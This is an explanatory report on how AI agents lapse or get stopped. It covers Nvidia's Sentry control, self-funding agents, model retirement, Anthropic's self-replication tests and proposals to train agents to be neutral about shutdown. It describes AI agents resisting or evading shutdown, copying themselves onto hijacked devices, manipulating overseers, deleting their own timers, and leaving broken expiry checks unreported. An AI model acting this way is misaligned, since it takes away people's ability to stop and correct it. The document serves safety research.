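Nvidia sells a hardware control for AI agents called Sentry, which it launched on 28 September 2026, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a data processing unit separate from the processors that run the agent and its model. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that Sentry inspects the agent's requests and the responses, verifies the agent's identity and controls its access to data and tools. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross the boundary of its software environment.

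Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls Sentry a "kill switch" in its headline but describes it as a safety net, not a universal off switch. Sentry acts when it detects a violation, and chips need no licence renewal to keep working. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out that the control is not part of the graphics chip and that the operator decides what agents may do. Someone who steals the graphics chip could therefore run it in a server without Sentry, or with their own rules. Sentry leaves control with the customer, which may be why Nvidia can sell it while opposing kill switches.

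An operator could still use Sentry to make agents lapse by giving them credentials with an end date and having Sentry refuse them after that date. Nvidia designed Sentry to keep working even if an agent takes over the host computer, so the agent should not be able to switch off the date check. The operator could still switch it off, so Sentry is useful against runaway agents but doesn't help a regulator who distrusts the operator.

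## Agents that depend on money or a hosted model

A chip costs money to run even with a valid licence, and most agents run on chips that belong to someone else. An agent can therefore lapse without an end date or a licence if its money runs out or the company hosting its model withdraws the model. The company is then the enforcement point, although it usually acts for business reasons unrelated to the agent.

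### Agents that pay for their own computing

Automaton, an open-source program that Conway Research released in 2026, builds agents around this dependency. Each agent has a cryptocurrency wallet and runs on a rented virtual machine. It pays for the machine and every call to its language model with money it is supposed to earn itself. The software sorts agents into four tiers by remaining credit. An agent with little credit switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and one with no credit stops. A background program called a heartbeat checks the balance even while the agent's main loop sleeps. Unlike Deochake's heartbeats, it doesn't authorize an agent to keep running.

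Automaton agents can edit their own code, so they could delete a step counter, but they can't refill an empty balance this way because the provider keeps the account on its own computers.

Automaton's code is public, and agents run on Conway's cloud. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis describes one that ran there for more than 230 hours and paid for its computing in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The post is written in the agent's voice, and no outsider seems to have checked its claims.

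Build or Die, another service for agents that pay their own running costs, calculates how long an agent can keep running by dividing its balance by its rate of spending. According to its *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups*, an agent gets a warning status when it has less than three days of money left and a critical one when it has less than a day. When the deposit is gone, the owner has 24 hours to add money before the service gives up the virtual machine. The service's list of former agents distinguishes lapse from on-demand shutdown, giving "budget exhausted" as the reason one agent ended after 194 cycles of work and "user killed" as the reason another ended after 36.

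These services take payment in advance, but ordinary cloud accounts often don't. If a provider bills monthly and allows 30 days for payment, an agent can run for about two months after its owner stops paying. A forgotten agent with a company credit card on file may never stop, because the provider charges the card each month without anyone deciding to continue. If an agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, anyone who knows the wallet's address can send money to it, so the owner can't prevent a stranger from funding a renewal.

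### How long the money lasts

If an agent has a balance B, spends s a day and earns r a day, it lasts

T = B / (s − r) days,

provided that s is greater than r. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a blog post also written in an agent's voice, supplies figures for an example. The agent spent $2,370 in 79 days, or $30 a day, and earned $50, or about 63 cents a day. The table shows how long a balance of $2,370 would last at different incomes.

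| Income per day | Net spending per day | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | 79 days |
| $0.63 | $29.37 | 81 days |
| $15 | $15 | 158 days |
| $27 | $3 | 790 days |
| $29 | $1 | 2,370 days, or about 6.5 years |
| $30 or more | None | Never |

The agent's actual income would have bought it less than two extra days. All five of its ways of earning money failed within about 40 days. For example, one platform suspended its account, and every bid it made on another failed. An agent like this depends on whoever pays the other $2,320, and that person can end its run by not paying. But one agent's experience can't show how much others earn, and these services are trying to achieve what is in the last row of the table. Build or Die calls an agent that can't fund itself indefinitely "a debugging tool, not a business".

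Real income also varies from day to day, so even a profitable agent can run out of money after a bad month. Suppose it makes an average profit of m a day, with a standard deviation (the usual size of the daily swings) of σ. If the swings are independent, the chance that it ever runs out is roughly

e^(−2mB/σ²).

An agent that starts with $500 and makes an average profit of $5 a day, with swings of $100, has about a 61% chance of running out of money at some point. If it starts with $2,370, the chance falls to about 9%, so an agent that has already saved money is much harder to stop this way. If income only equals spending on average, the agent will eventually run out, but it may take a very long time.

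An agent can also make its money last longer by spending less. If the $30-a-day agent halves its spending once half its balance is gone, it lasts 118 days instead of 79, even if it earns nothing. Automaton's cheaper tiers have this effect, so its designers can't predict an agent's end date from its opening balance alone.

Money has an advantage over a step counter when someone copies an agent. The balance sits with a provider or on a blockchain, so a fork duplicates the key to the wallet but not the money in it. Two copies that each spend $30 a day use up $2,370 in about 40 days. Restoring a backup doesn't bring back spent money, either. Zhu and Wang's ledger works in much the same way, except that it never increases an agent's allowance for doing well, whereas two copies may earn twice as much money as one.

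A bigger problem is that income doesn't measure whether anyone should want the agent to continue. A fraudulent agent may earn more than a useful one. *position when ai earns its own existence*, a criticism of Automaton, argues that making an agent's survival depend on its earnings gives it a reason to follow the letter of its rules while violating their purpose. It also objects that the only safety mechanism is the agent's audit of itself. The argument is based on Automaton's design rather than experiments, but the incentive is real. A fixed budget that the agent can't add to would avoid this incentive.

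### Bardo's three clocks

The Bardo project proposes two further limits that income doesn't remove. Its agents, called Golems, would trade in decentralised finance (financial services run by programs on a blockchain). Bardo's *The Mortality Thesis* gives each Golem three "mortality clocks", any one of which can end it. Bardo measures time in ticks, the steps of the agent's main loop.

| Clock | What it tracks | Default settings |
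|---|---|---|
| Economic | The Golem's remaining money | It economises below 30% of its funds and prepares to end below 5% |
| Epistemic | How accurate its predictions were over the last 2,000 ticks | Below 35%, it has 500 ticks to recover |
| Stochastic | A random draw at every tick | One chance in a million of ending, rising to at most one in a thousand |

Bardo's *Economic Mortality* specifies that every computation, model call and transaction fee reduces the Golem's balance. The Golem's behaviour also depends on a "vitality" score, which multiplies its scores for money and accuracy and falls slightly with age. A new Golem with 30% of its funds and 40% accuracy scores 0.5 on each, so its vitality is 0.25. Either problem alone would leave it at about 0.5, where it starts to economise. At 0.25 it begins preparing to end, and below 0.1 it starts its final shutdown procedure.

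The random clock is based on game theory. Suppose two agents know they will deal with each other exactly 100 times. Neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in the last round, since the other will have no later chance to punish it for cheating. Both can foresee this, so they have no selfish reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. If the agents don't know which round is the last, this reasoning can't begin. An unpredictable end also makes it harder for an agent to plan around its own shutdown.

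At a constant chance h of ending per tick, a Golem survives n ticks with probability

(1 − h)ⁿ.

Half of all Golems would be gone after about 693,000 ticks if h were one in a million, and after 693 ticks if h were one in a thousand. If a tick took one minute, these times would be 481 days and less than 12 hours. Each copy draws separately, so forking weakens the limit. At the lower rate, one Golem has a 37% chance of surviving a million ticks, but there is a 60% chance that at least one of two copies survives that long.

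Bardo's reason for the accuracy clock is weaker. It rests on a study of 32 datasets in which 91% of machine-learning models became less accurate over time. Declining accuracy is a good reason to update a model, but not necessarily to end the agent that uses it, and Bardo also cites research in which retraining improved accuracy. Bardo further argues that short-lived agents can't accumulate false memories planted by an attacker, but a new Golem may inherit up to 2,048 pieces of its predecessor's knowledge, which could include planted memories.

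All this is a specification. Bardo's *What is a Golem*, last updated on 14 March 2026, names a code repository and its components. But the documents on mortality are marked as drafts, and *The Mortality Thesis* reports no results from running Golems.

The clocks also would not bind someone who runs a Golem on their own machine. Bardo's *Owner Controls* puts the mortality settings in a file that the owner can edit. For self-hosted Golems, the money clock is off by default, and a setting called "immortal" turns off the other two. Bardo's *The Immortal Control* presents this setting as an experiment and predicts that immortal Golems will perform measurably worse over time. Even if they do, an owner who wants a Golem to keep running can use the setting.

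### Agents whose model retires

An agent that calls a hosted model also depends on the provider continuing to offer it. In February 2026, Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own API, about a year after releasing it. Requests that named the model then failed, so an agent configured to call it there could no longer plan its next step, even if its machine, memory and credentials still worked.

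Anthropic had announced the retirement date months earlier, so an owner who read the notice could switch the agent to a newer model by changing one line in its settings. Some agent frameworks switch automatically, trying a second model when the first returns an error. Agents that reached Claude through a cloud company could run for longer, because these companies set their own retirement dates. Agents stopped working if nobody maintained them and they had no second model to fall back on.

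When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in the same month, nothing stopped, because ChatGPT moved its users' conversations to a newer model. Developers could still call GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. The same retirement can therefore end an agent, replace its model or leave it unaffected, depending on how the agent reaches the model.

Switching an agent to a different model is easy because most of the agent is outside the model. *THE LOOP IS THE LAB* describes agents that keep their state in ordinary files, so an owner can change the model without losing the agent's memory or personality. This is convenient for the owner, but it makes retiring a model a poor way to end an agent. The new model can also take over permissions that the owner granted with the old one in mind.

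Retirement is useful as a lapse mechanism because it stops forgotten agents more reliably than maintained ones. But it can take a year or more, and it stops forgotten agents whether they send hospital appointment reminders or spam. The provider also usually keeps the weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could offer a retired model again.

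### A battery behind the timer

Neither money nor a hosted model is a very precise limit, but each can back up a timer. International law has required such a combination for some landmines since the 1990s. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1996, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Its Technical Annex sets two limits:

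- At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- At most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

The timer that blows up the mine can meet the first limit on its own. To meet the second, each mine must also have a backup called self-deactivation, in which a part the mine needs, such as its battery, runs out permanently. The battery doesn't need to detect or respond to the timer's failure.

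The probability that a mine still works is

P(timer fails) × P(battery outlasts 120 days, given that the timer failed).

If the timer fails in 10% of mines, the battery backup can fail in at most 1% of those, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Of a million mines, 100,000 would still be live after the timers had run, and 1,000 after the batteries had run down. Two fairly ordinary mechanisms can therefore replace a single timer that would have to work 99.9% of the time.

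A manufacturer who tests batteries separately and finds that 1% last too long can use that figure in the formula only if battery failures are independent of timer failures. Suppose cold ground makes timers run slow and batteries last longer. The mines whose timers failed would then be the most likely to have a working battery. In the worst case, every mine with a failed timer would also have a long-lasting battery, and 10% would still work after 120 days, 100 times the limit. Dependence can also help when one battery powers both the timer and the fuse, because a battery that dies early disables the timer but also makes the mine harmless.

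The same calculation applies to a company with 1,000 forgotten agents. If the time limit fails on 10% of them and 1% have a payment card that tops up their balance automatically, one agent should keep running, assuming the two failures are independent. But they probably have a common cause, because an owner who removed an agent's time limit to keep it running may well have set up automatic payment for the same reason. If half of the agents without a working time limit have such a card, 50 keep running.

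An agent that can edit its own time limit may also be better than average at earning money. Unlike a mine, a surviving agent may be able to copy itself, so a few survivors can multiply again, as computer worms did. A backup should therefore depend on something that can't easily be changed through the owner's settings or the agent's abilities, such as a prepaid account that accepts no further deposits.

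### Anthropic's replication experiments

A lack of money stops only agents that have to pay for their computing. If an agent ran on hijacked machines, their owners would pay instead. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines how close AI models are to spreading across cheap household devices in this way. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, tested the necessary abilities separately. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the details of each test, and 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds who set up what.

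| Test | Who did the setting up | Model that ran on the devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Android TV boxes, about $55 each | The researchers | Gemma4-26B-A4B, with 26 billion parameters | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Nine types of hardware, from small boards to servers | Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B | Worked on eight of the nine |
| Eight simulated Android devices | GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | Reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other |

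The TV boxes show that a fairly capable model can run on very cheap hardware, but very slowly. At 0.39 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes about 21 minutes. The researchers themselves divided the model among the boxes, so the test didn't involve replication.

In the third test, GLM-5.2 did carry out the whole sequence, but it didn't copy itself. It takes up more than a terabyte, too much for the simulated devices, so it installed a much smaller model on them. The researchers had also deliberately left the devices open. Gupta (2026) notes in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that Anthropic removed some security steps. None of the other openly available models in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic stressed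 that it had not shown an autonomous AI spreading across real household devices.

So the models that could manage the process were too big for the devices, and smaller ones made too many mistakes. Zhou and Freeman expected models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if such models kept improving at their past rate. That projection uses a general index of AI capability, so it assumes that a small model with the same overall score as GLM-5.2 would do equally well at this task.

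Speed is a separate obstacle. Anthropic estimates that on the TV boxes, the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and the 26-billion-parameter one 71 to 150 hours. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would require about 6,300 years of agent work, even at the fastest speed. The elapsed time would be shorter because each new copy could share the work. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one could become 133,000 in about 51 days, if there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody cleaned them up.

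The figure of 133,000 copies comes from Anthropic's comparison with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million infected devices. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model, the network would have about as much computing power for running models as 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which a mid-sized company can rent. The danger would come less from the amount of computing power than from the lack of a single provider, account or owner through which someone could stop the network.

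Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear but criticises the study. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he said the break-in on the simulated network was trivial. He also called the term "self-replicating" something of a misnomer because, unlike a worm, a model divided among several devices doesn't put a complete copy of itself on each one. Earlier malware ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each. Bailey thinks AI could take over that work, which would change the costs of attack and defence, but he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way".

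Bailey's criticism of the test matters more for lapse than his criticism of the term. A group of 15 boxes that runs one model between them needs no outside account, whatever it is called. But a test on open devices shows little about how many real devices such an agent could reach. He recommends the usual defences, such as installing security updates, isolating devices and using good passwords.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested a wider range of the abilities an agent would need. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into obtaining money and computing, getting the weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. The best model tested in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half the tasks in 15 of 20 groups. Models had difficulty passing the identity checks that some cloud providers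 require, which suggests that paying for computing was a real limit then.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported a 60% success rate on its replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. It still considered replication outside the laboratory unlikely to succeed, partly because models had trouble keeping access to new machines. The tests use simplified tasks. The tested models are now at least a year old, so current models would probably score higher.

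### Openly published weights

If anyone can download a model's weights, a provider can't retire the model or disable it with an expiring key. A hosting company can stop offering it, but an agent's owner can move to another company or run the model at home. Scientific American describes an experimental AI worm that researchers built in 2026 with a freely available model and confined to an isolated virtual network. If the worm had used a commercial model through an online account, the model's provider could have closed the account.

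A developer could train the model to refuse such tasks before publishing it, but users can train that refusal away. Chris Canal, chief executive of the AI-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that "there's nothing robust so far" that would prevent an open-weight model from acting as a worm.

Cost still limits the largest open models. The weights of GLM-5.2 are free, but in Anthropic's test the model needed a powerful server separate from the devices it was spreading to. Someone has to pay for that server, and if it shuts down, the small models already installed keep running but can't continue the spread. A small model that could carry out the whole sequence wouldn't need the server.

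## Agents trained not to prolong their own run

The mechanisms described so far limit what an agent can do once its time is up, whether or not it tries to prolong its run. A developer could also train the agent not to try. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that AI models have interfered with limits on their own running in some tests. They warn that more capable agents might manipulate their overseers or copy themselves to new servers to avoid shutdown.

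In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, proposes making agents neutral about when they stop. This neutrality would be a backup in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

### Preferences between runs of the same length

Thornley defines a trajectory as one possible "life" of an agent, and its length as the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first when offered both. If it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, it lacks a preference between them. These definitions cover only behaviour, so they don't require an agent to have feelings about shutdown.

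The proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. For example, an agent that processes invoices should always choose a one-day run with ten invoices over a one-day run with eight. But it should choose at random between a one-day run with ten invoices and a two-day run, whether the two-day run has 20 invoices or 200.

An agent that gives every run a score can't behave like this. If 10 invoices in one day and 20 in two days have equal scores, a 21st invoice breaks the tie and gives the agent a reason to keep running. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause shutdown, even when they have to give something up to do so. One condition is that small improvements break ties in this way, and POST avoids the result by dropping it.

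### Why a neutral agent doesn't pay for more time

Real agents rarely know how long they will run, so they choose between lotteries, which are sets of possible trajectories with a probability for each. Thornley's argument has four steps:

1. POST and three conditions on competent choice imply that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that leave exactly the same lengths possible.
2. A competent agent doesn't pay to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference among them. Someone who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream wheel equally won't bribe the seller to favour one.
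3. Together, these imply Neutrality. If two options leave the same lengths possible, and one is at least as good at every length and better at one or more, the agent always chooses that option.
4. If the agent also never chooses an option when a preferred one is available, it never resists shutdown in situations where resisting is costly. "Costly" means that some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good at every length and better at one or more.

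These implications are proofs, but the claim that competent agents will meet the extra conditions is a prediction about how training will turn out.

Suppose the invoice agent's lease will probably end after one day. The agent could use part of the first day to get the lease extended, but it would then handle two fewer invoices that day.

| | Leaves the lease alone | Pays for an extension |
|---|---|---|
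| Chance that the run ends after one day | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that it ends after two days | 10% | 90% |
| Invoices processed in a one-day run | 10 | 8 |
| Invoices processed in a two-day run | 20 | 18 |
| Expected number of invoices | 11 | 17 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of invoices extends the lease. A neutral agent compares runs of the same length. It leaves the lease alone because doing so gives 10 invoices instead of 8 in a one-day run and 20 instead of 18 in a two-day run. Its decision does not depend on the chances in the first two rows.

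Such an agent can still plan ahead. Thornley derives a stronger condition, under which the agent adds up its scores for every possible run length. If it could spend the first day writing software and process 35 invoices on the second, its scores would add up to 0 + 35 = 35, compared with 10 + 20 = 30 for ordinary work, so it would write the software.

Thornley argues that training an agent to choose at random between short and long runs would not make it resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent never completely rules out any run length. Resisting and allowing shutdown therefore leave the same lengths possible, and Neutrality applies.

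Neutrality doesn't stop an agent from blocking its own shutdown when doing so doesn't hinder its other goals. Thornley's example is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. A software agent could also delete its own timer while clearing unused programs from a computer. The remedy is to have several independent ways to stop the agent.

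Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of being shut down at the next step, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. A neutral agent steals, because $2 is better than $1 however long its run turns out to be. The threat of not renewing its lease therefore wouldn't deter it. Thornley accepts this drawback because people can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal.

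### Leases that end without a signal

To apply POST to a lapse, the developer has to define shutdown. Thornley suggests defining it as the agent receiving a specific signal to stop. A robot can then be neutral about shutdown and still avoid passing cars, because being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown. A run in which the signal never arrives is treated as having a separate length.

But a lapse can happen without a stop command. If the invoice agent's lease runs out and services begin to refuse its requests, the stop signal never arrives, whether or not the agent pays for an extension. Both options then have the same length under this definition, so the agent pays for the extension because it raises the expected number of invoices from 11 to 17.

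Thornley doesn't discuss this case. One solution would be to count expiry as a shutdown during training and have the agent framework send a signal when the lease ends. Failed renewals are harder to handle because an agent may not be able to tell them apart from ordinary network faults, which a useful agent should try to fix.

### Rewards for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a training method for POST in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Their agents moved around a gridworld, a small board with walls and coins, where the game ended after a fixed number of moves unless the agent pressed a button that delayed the end. The agent played the same board repeatedly without remembering its earlier choices. For a coin of value c, it received

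reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the current game, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths and m is the most it could collect at this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m makes the best result at any length worth 1 before the first factor is applied, so longer games have no advantage. The first factor rewards variety. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long game twice gets 0.9 on its third try for the best long game, but 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11, for the best short one. The agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember its choices, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible in either case.

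Thornley and colleagues' study, published in a journal in December 2025, used a simple learning method and a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 boards, including rotated and reflected versions, and tested them on 200 boards with new layouts. They trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each.

Their neutrality score measures how randomly an agent chooses between lengths. It is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths equally often. The agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored close to zero. A constant 79–21 split would score about 0.75, so many of these choices were probably uneven.

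The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than the ordinary agents did, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the new agents from memorising the training boards. However, this measure doesn't penalise an agent for choosing a short game with few coins, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, so it can't show that neutral agents would do as much work overall.

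### Tests with language models

A June 2026 paper, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, adds two language models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on 2,048 written questions, each offering a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. They then used 500 questions about new kinds of task to test whether the models chose evenly between short and long runs.

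Another 500 questions tested Neutrality, which the training had not directly rewarded. In each question, a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every length, much as in the invoice example.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying for a longer run | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
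| Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training clearly carried over to the new type of question, but Neutrality requires the probability of paying to be zero. How often a model would pay depends heavily on how the surrounding software selects its output. If the models sampled their choices from the average probabilities after training, Qwen would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten independent situations, and Llama about 92%. If they always chose the most likely option, they would almost never pay.

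Llama's answers to control questions suggest that it learned a cruder rule than Neutrality, because it became reluctant to affect its shutdown even when doing so had no downside or improved its score at every run length. Qwen's answers followed the theory more closely. An earlier version of the test used a smaller Llama model and mentioned a human overseer whom the model could influence. In that version, training lowered how often the model influenced the overseer from 91% to 47%.

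All these models chose from lettered options in a described situation, and none had a real lease to extend. The researchers compared them with the original models rather than with models trained on the same questions with an ordinary reward, so part of the change may come from practice with the format. They plan to test agents that use computers and websites.

### An agent whose goal is to be shut down

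*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown an agent's only final goal. The agent would do useful work because its operator had promised to shut it down afterwards. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), a similar proposal from 2016 had no such arrangement, and its agent would try to shut down immediately if it could.

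Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers could use reinforcement learning to build such an agent, and that it would have less reason to pursue some dangerous subgoals, such as its own survival. It could also act as a trip wire. For example, if its off switch were behind a security barrier and it learned to get past the barrier, it would be expected to switch itself off, alerting the operator to its new ability.

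The main objection is that operators shut down agents that misbehave, so misbehaviour may be an agent's quickest way to reach its goal of being shut down. An agent with 1,000 invoices to process could delete the customer database instead, and serious damage would work better than minor damage. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome a related problem, which is that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down. One defence is that any goal that depends on people's behaviour gives an agent some reason to manipulate them.

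That defence doesn't fully answer the objection, because the usual response to harm is to shut the agent down, which is this agent's goal. The trip wire is a better answer, since an agent able to do great damage can often find an easier way to stop itself. But it doesn't cover an agent that can delete a database but can't reach its own off switch.

An expiry date would weaken an agent's temptation to do harm, but also its reason to work. If its run will end at five o'clock anyway, the agent has a reason to process the invoices only if it wants to stop sooner and the operator will stop it when it finishes.

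### Copies and successors

Thornley measures length by the agent's shutdown but doesn't settle whether the run continues when a successor takes over the work. Suppose each copy has its own run, and the invoice agent can start a copy in the time it takes to process one invoice. The agent and its copy together process 19 invoices in a one-day run and 39 in a two-day run, compared with 10 and 20 for the agent alone. A neutral agent therefore makes the copy. If the copy has a later end date, the work continues after the original stops, although neither has resisted its own shutdown.

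If all the copies instead count as one run, a neutral agent won't give anything up just to prolong that run, but it will still make the copy to process more invoices. A reply published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents* accepts that POST alone doesn't prevent an agent from creating sub-agents when they help at every run length, but adds that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them, so people would probably notice. An inherited end date would limit the copies' authority without relying on their training.

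Thornley's main answer is that exact copies will be neutral too, and that an agent would find it hard to make a capable successor that isn't neutral because it would have to retrain the model. This seems too optimistic for agents that can call other companies' models, since they can start a sub-agent on a model without POST training by sending it instructions, with no retraining. GLM-5.2 likewise set up a different model in Anthropic's replication test.

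An agent may also have a reason to build a helper in advance. In one of Thornley's examples, a helper delays shutdown only after good news, so good outcomes make up a larger share of the longer runs, and average earnings in those runs rise from $2.50 to $3.33. A neutral agent builds the helper if it is free but not if it costs $1. Thornley recommends keeping such arrangements expensive.

A copy of a shutdown-seeking agent would also aim to be shut down, but a helper with another goal might not. Critics add that versions without the shutdown goal would outlast the others, as worms without a working end date did. People who hold the weights of either kind of agent could also try to train the trait away. One pass through 2,048 questions changed the two language models substantially, so removing the change may take equally little training.

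### Repairing a broken timer

A neutral agent has no reason to keep its own expiry mechanism working if this takes any effort. Suppose the invoice agent notices that the lease server no longer checks end dates, and reporting the fault would take as long as processing one invoice. If it reported the fault, it would process 9 invoices instead of 10 in a one-day run and 19 instead of 20 in a two-day run, so it does not report it. For the same reason, it would not spend time disabling a working timer.

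The broader idea of corrigibility, which Soares and colleagues set out in 2015, requires an agent to repair safety measures and to keep doing so when it creates new agents. Thornley's proposal doesn't include this duty. Thornley criticises two rival designs because their agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands, but doesn't explain what incentive a neutral agent would have.

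A developer could give the agent a reason to report a fault, since POST allows almost any preferences between runs of the same length. If reporting a fault counted as much as two invoices, the invoice agent would score 11 instead of 10 in a one-day run and 21 instead of 20 in a two-day run, so it would report the fault. The published experiments didn't test this. A shutdown-seeking agent would already have a reason to repair a broken timer, but also a reason to speed up a working one.
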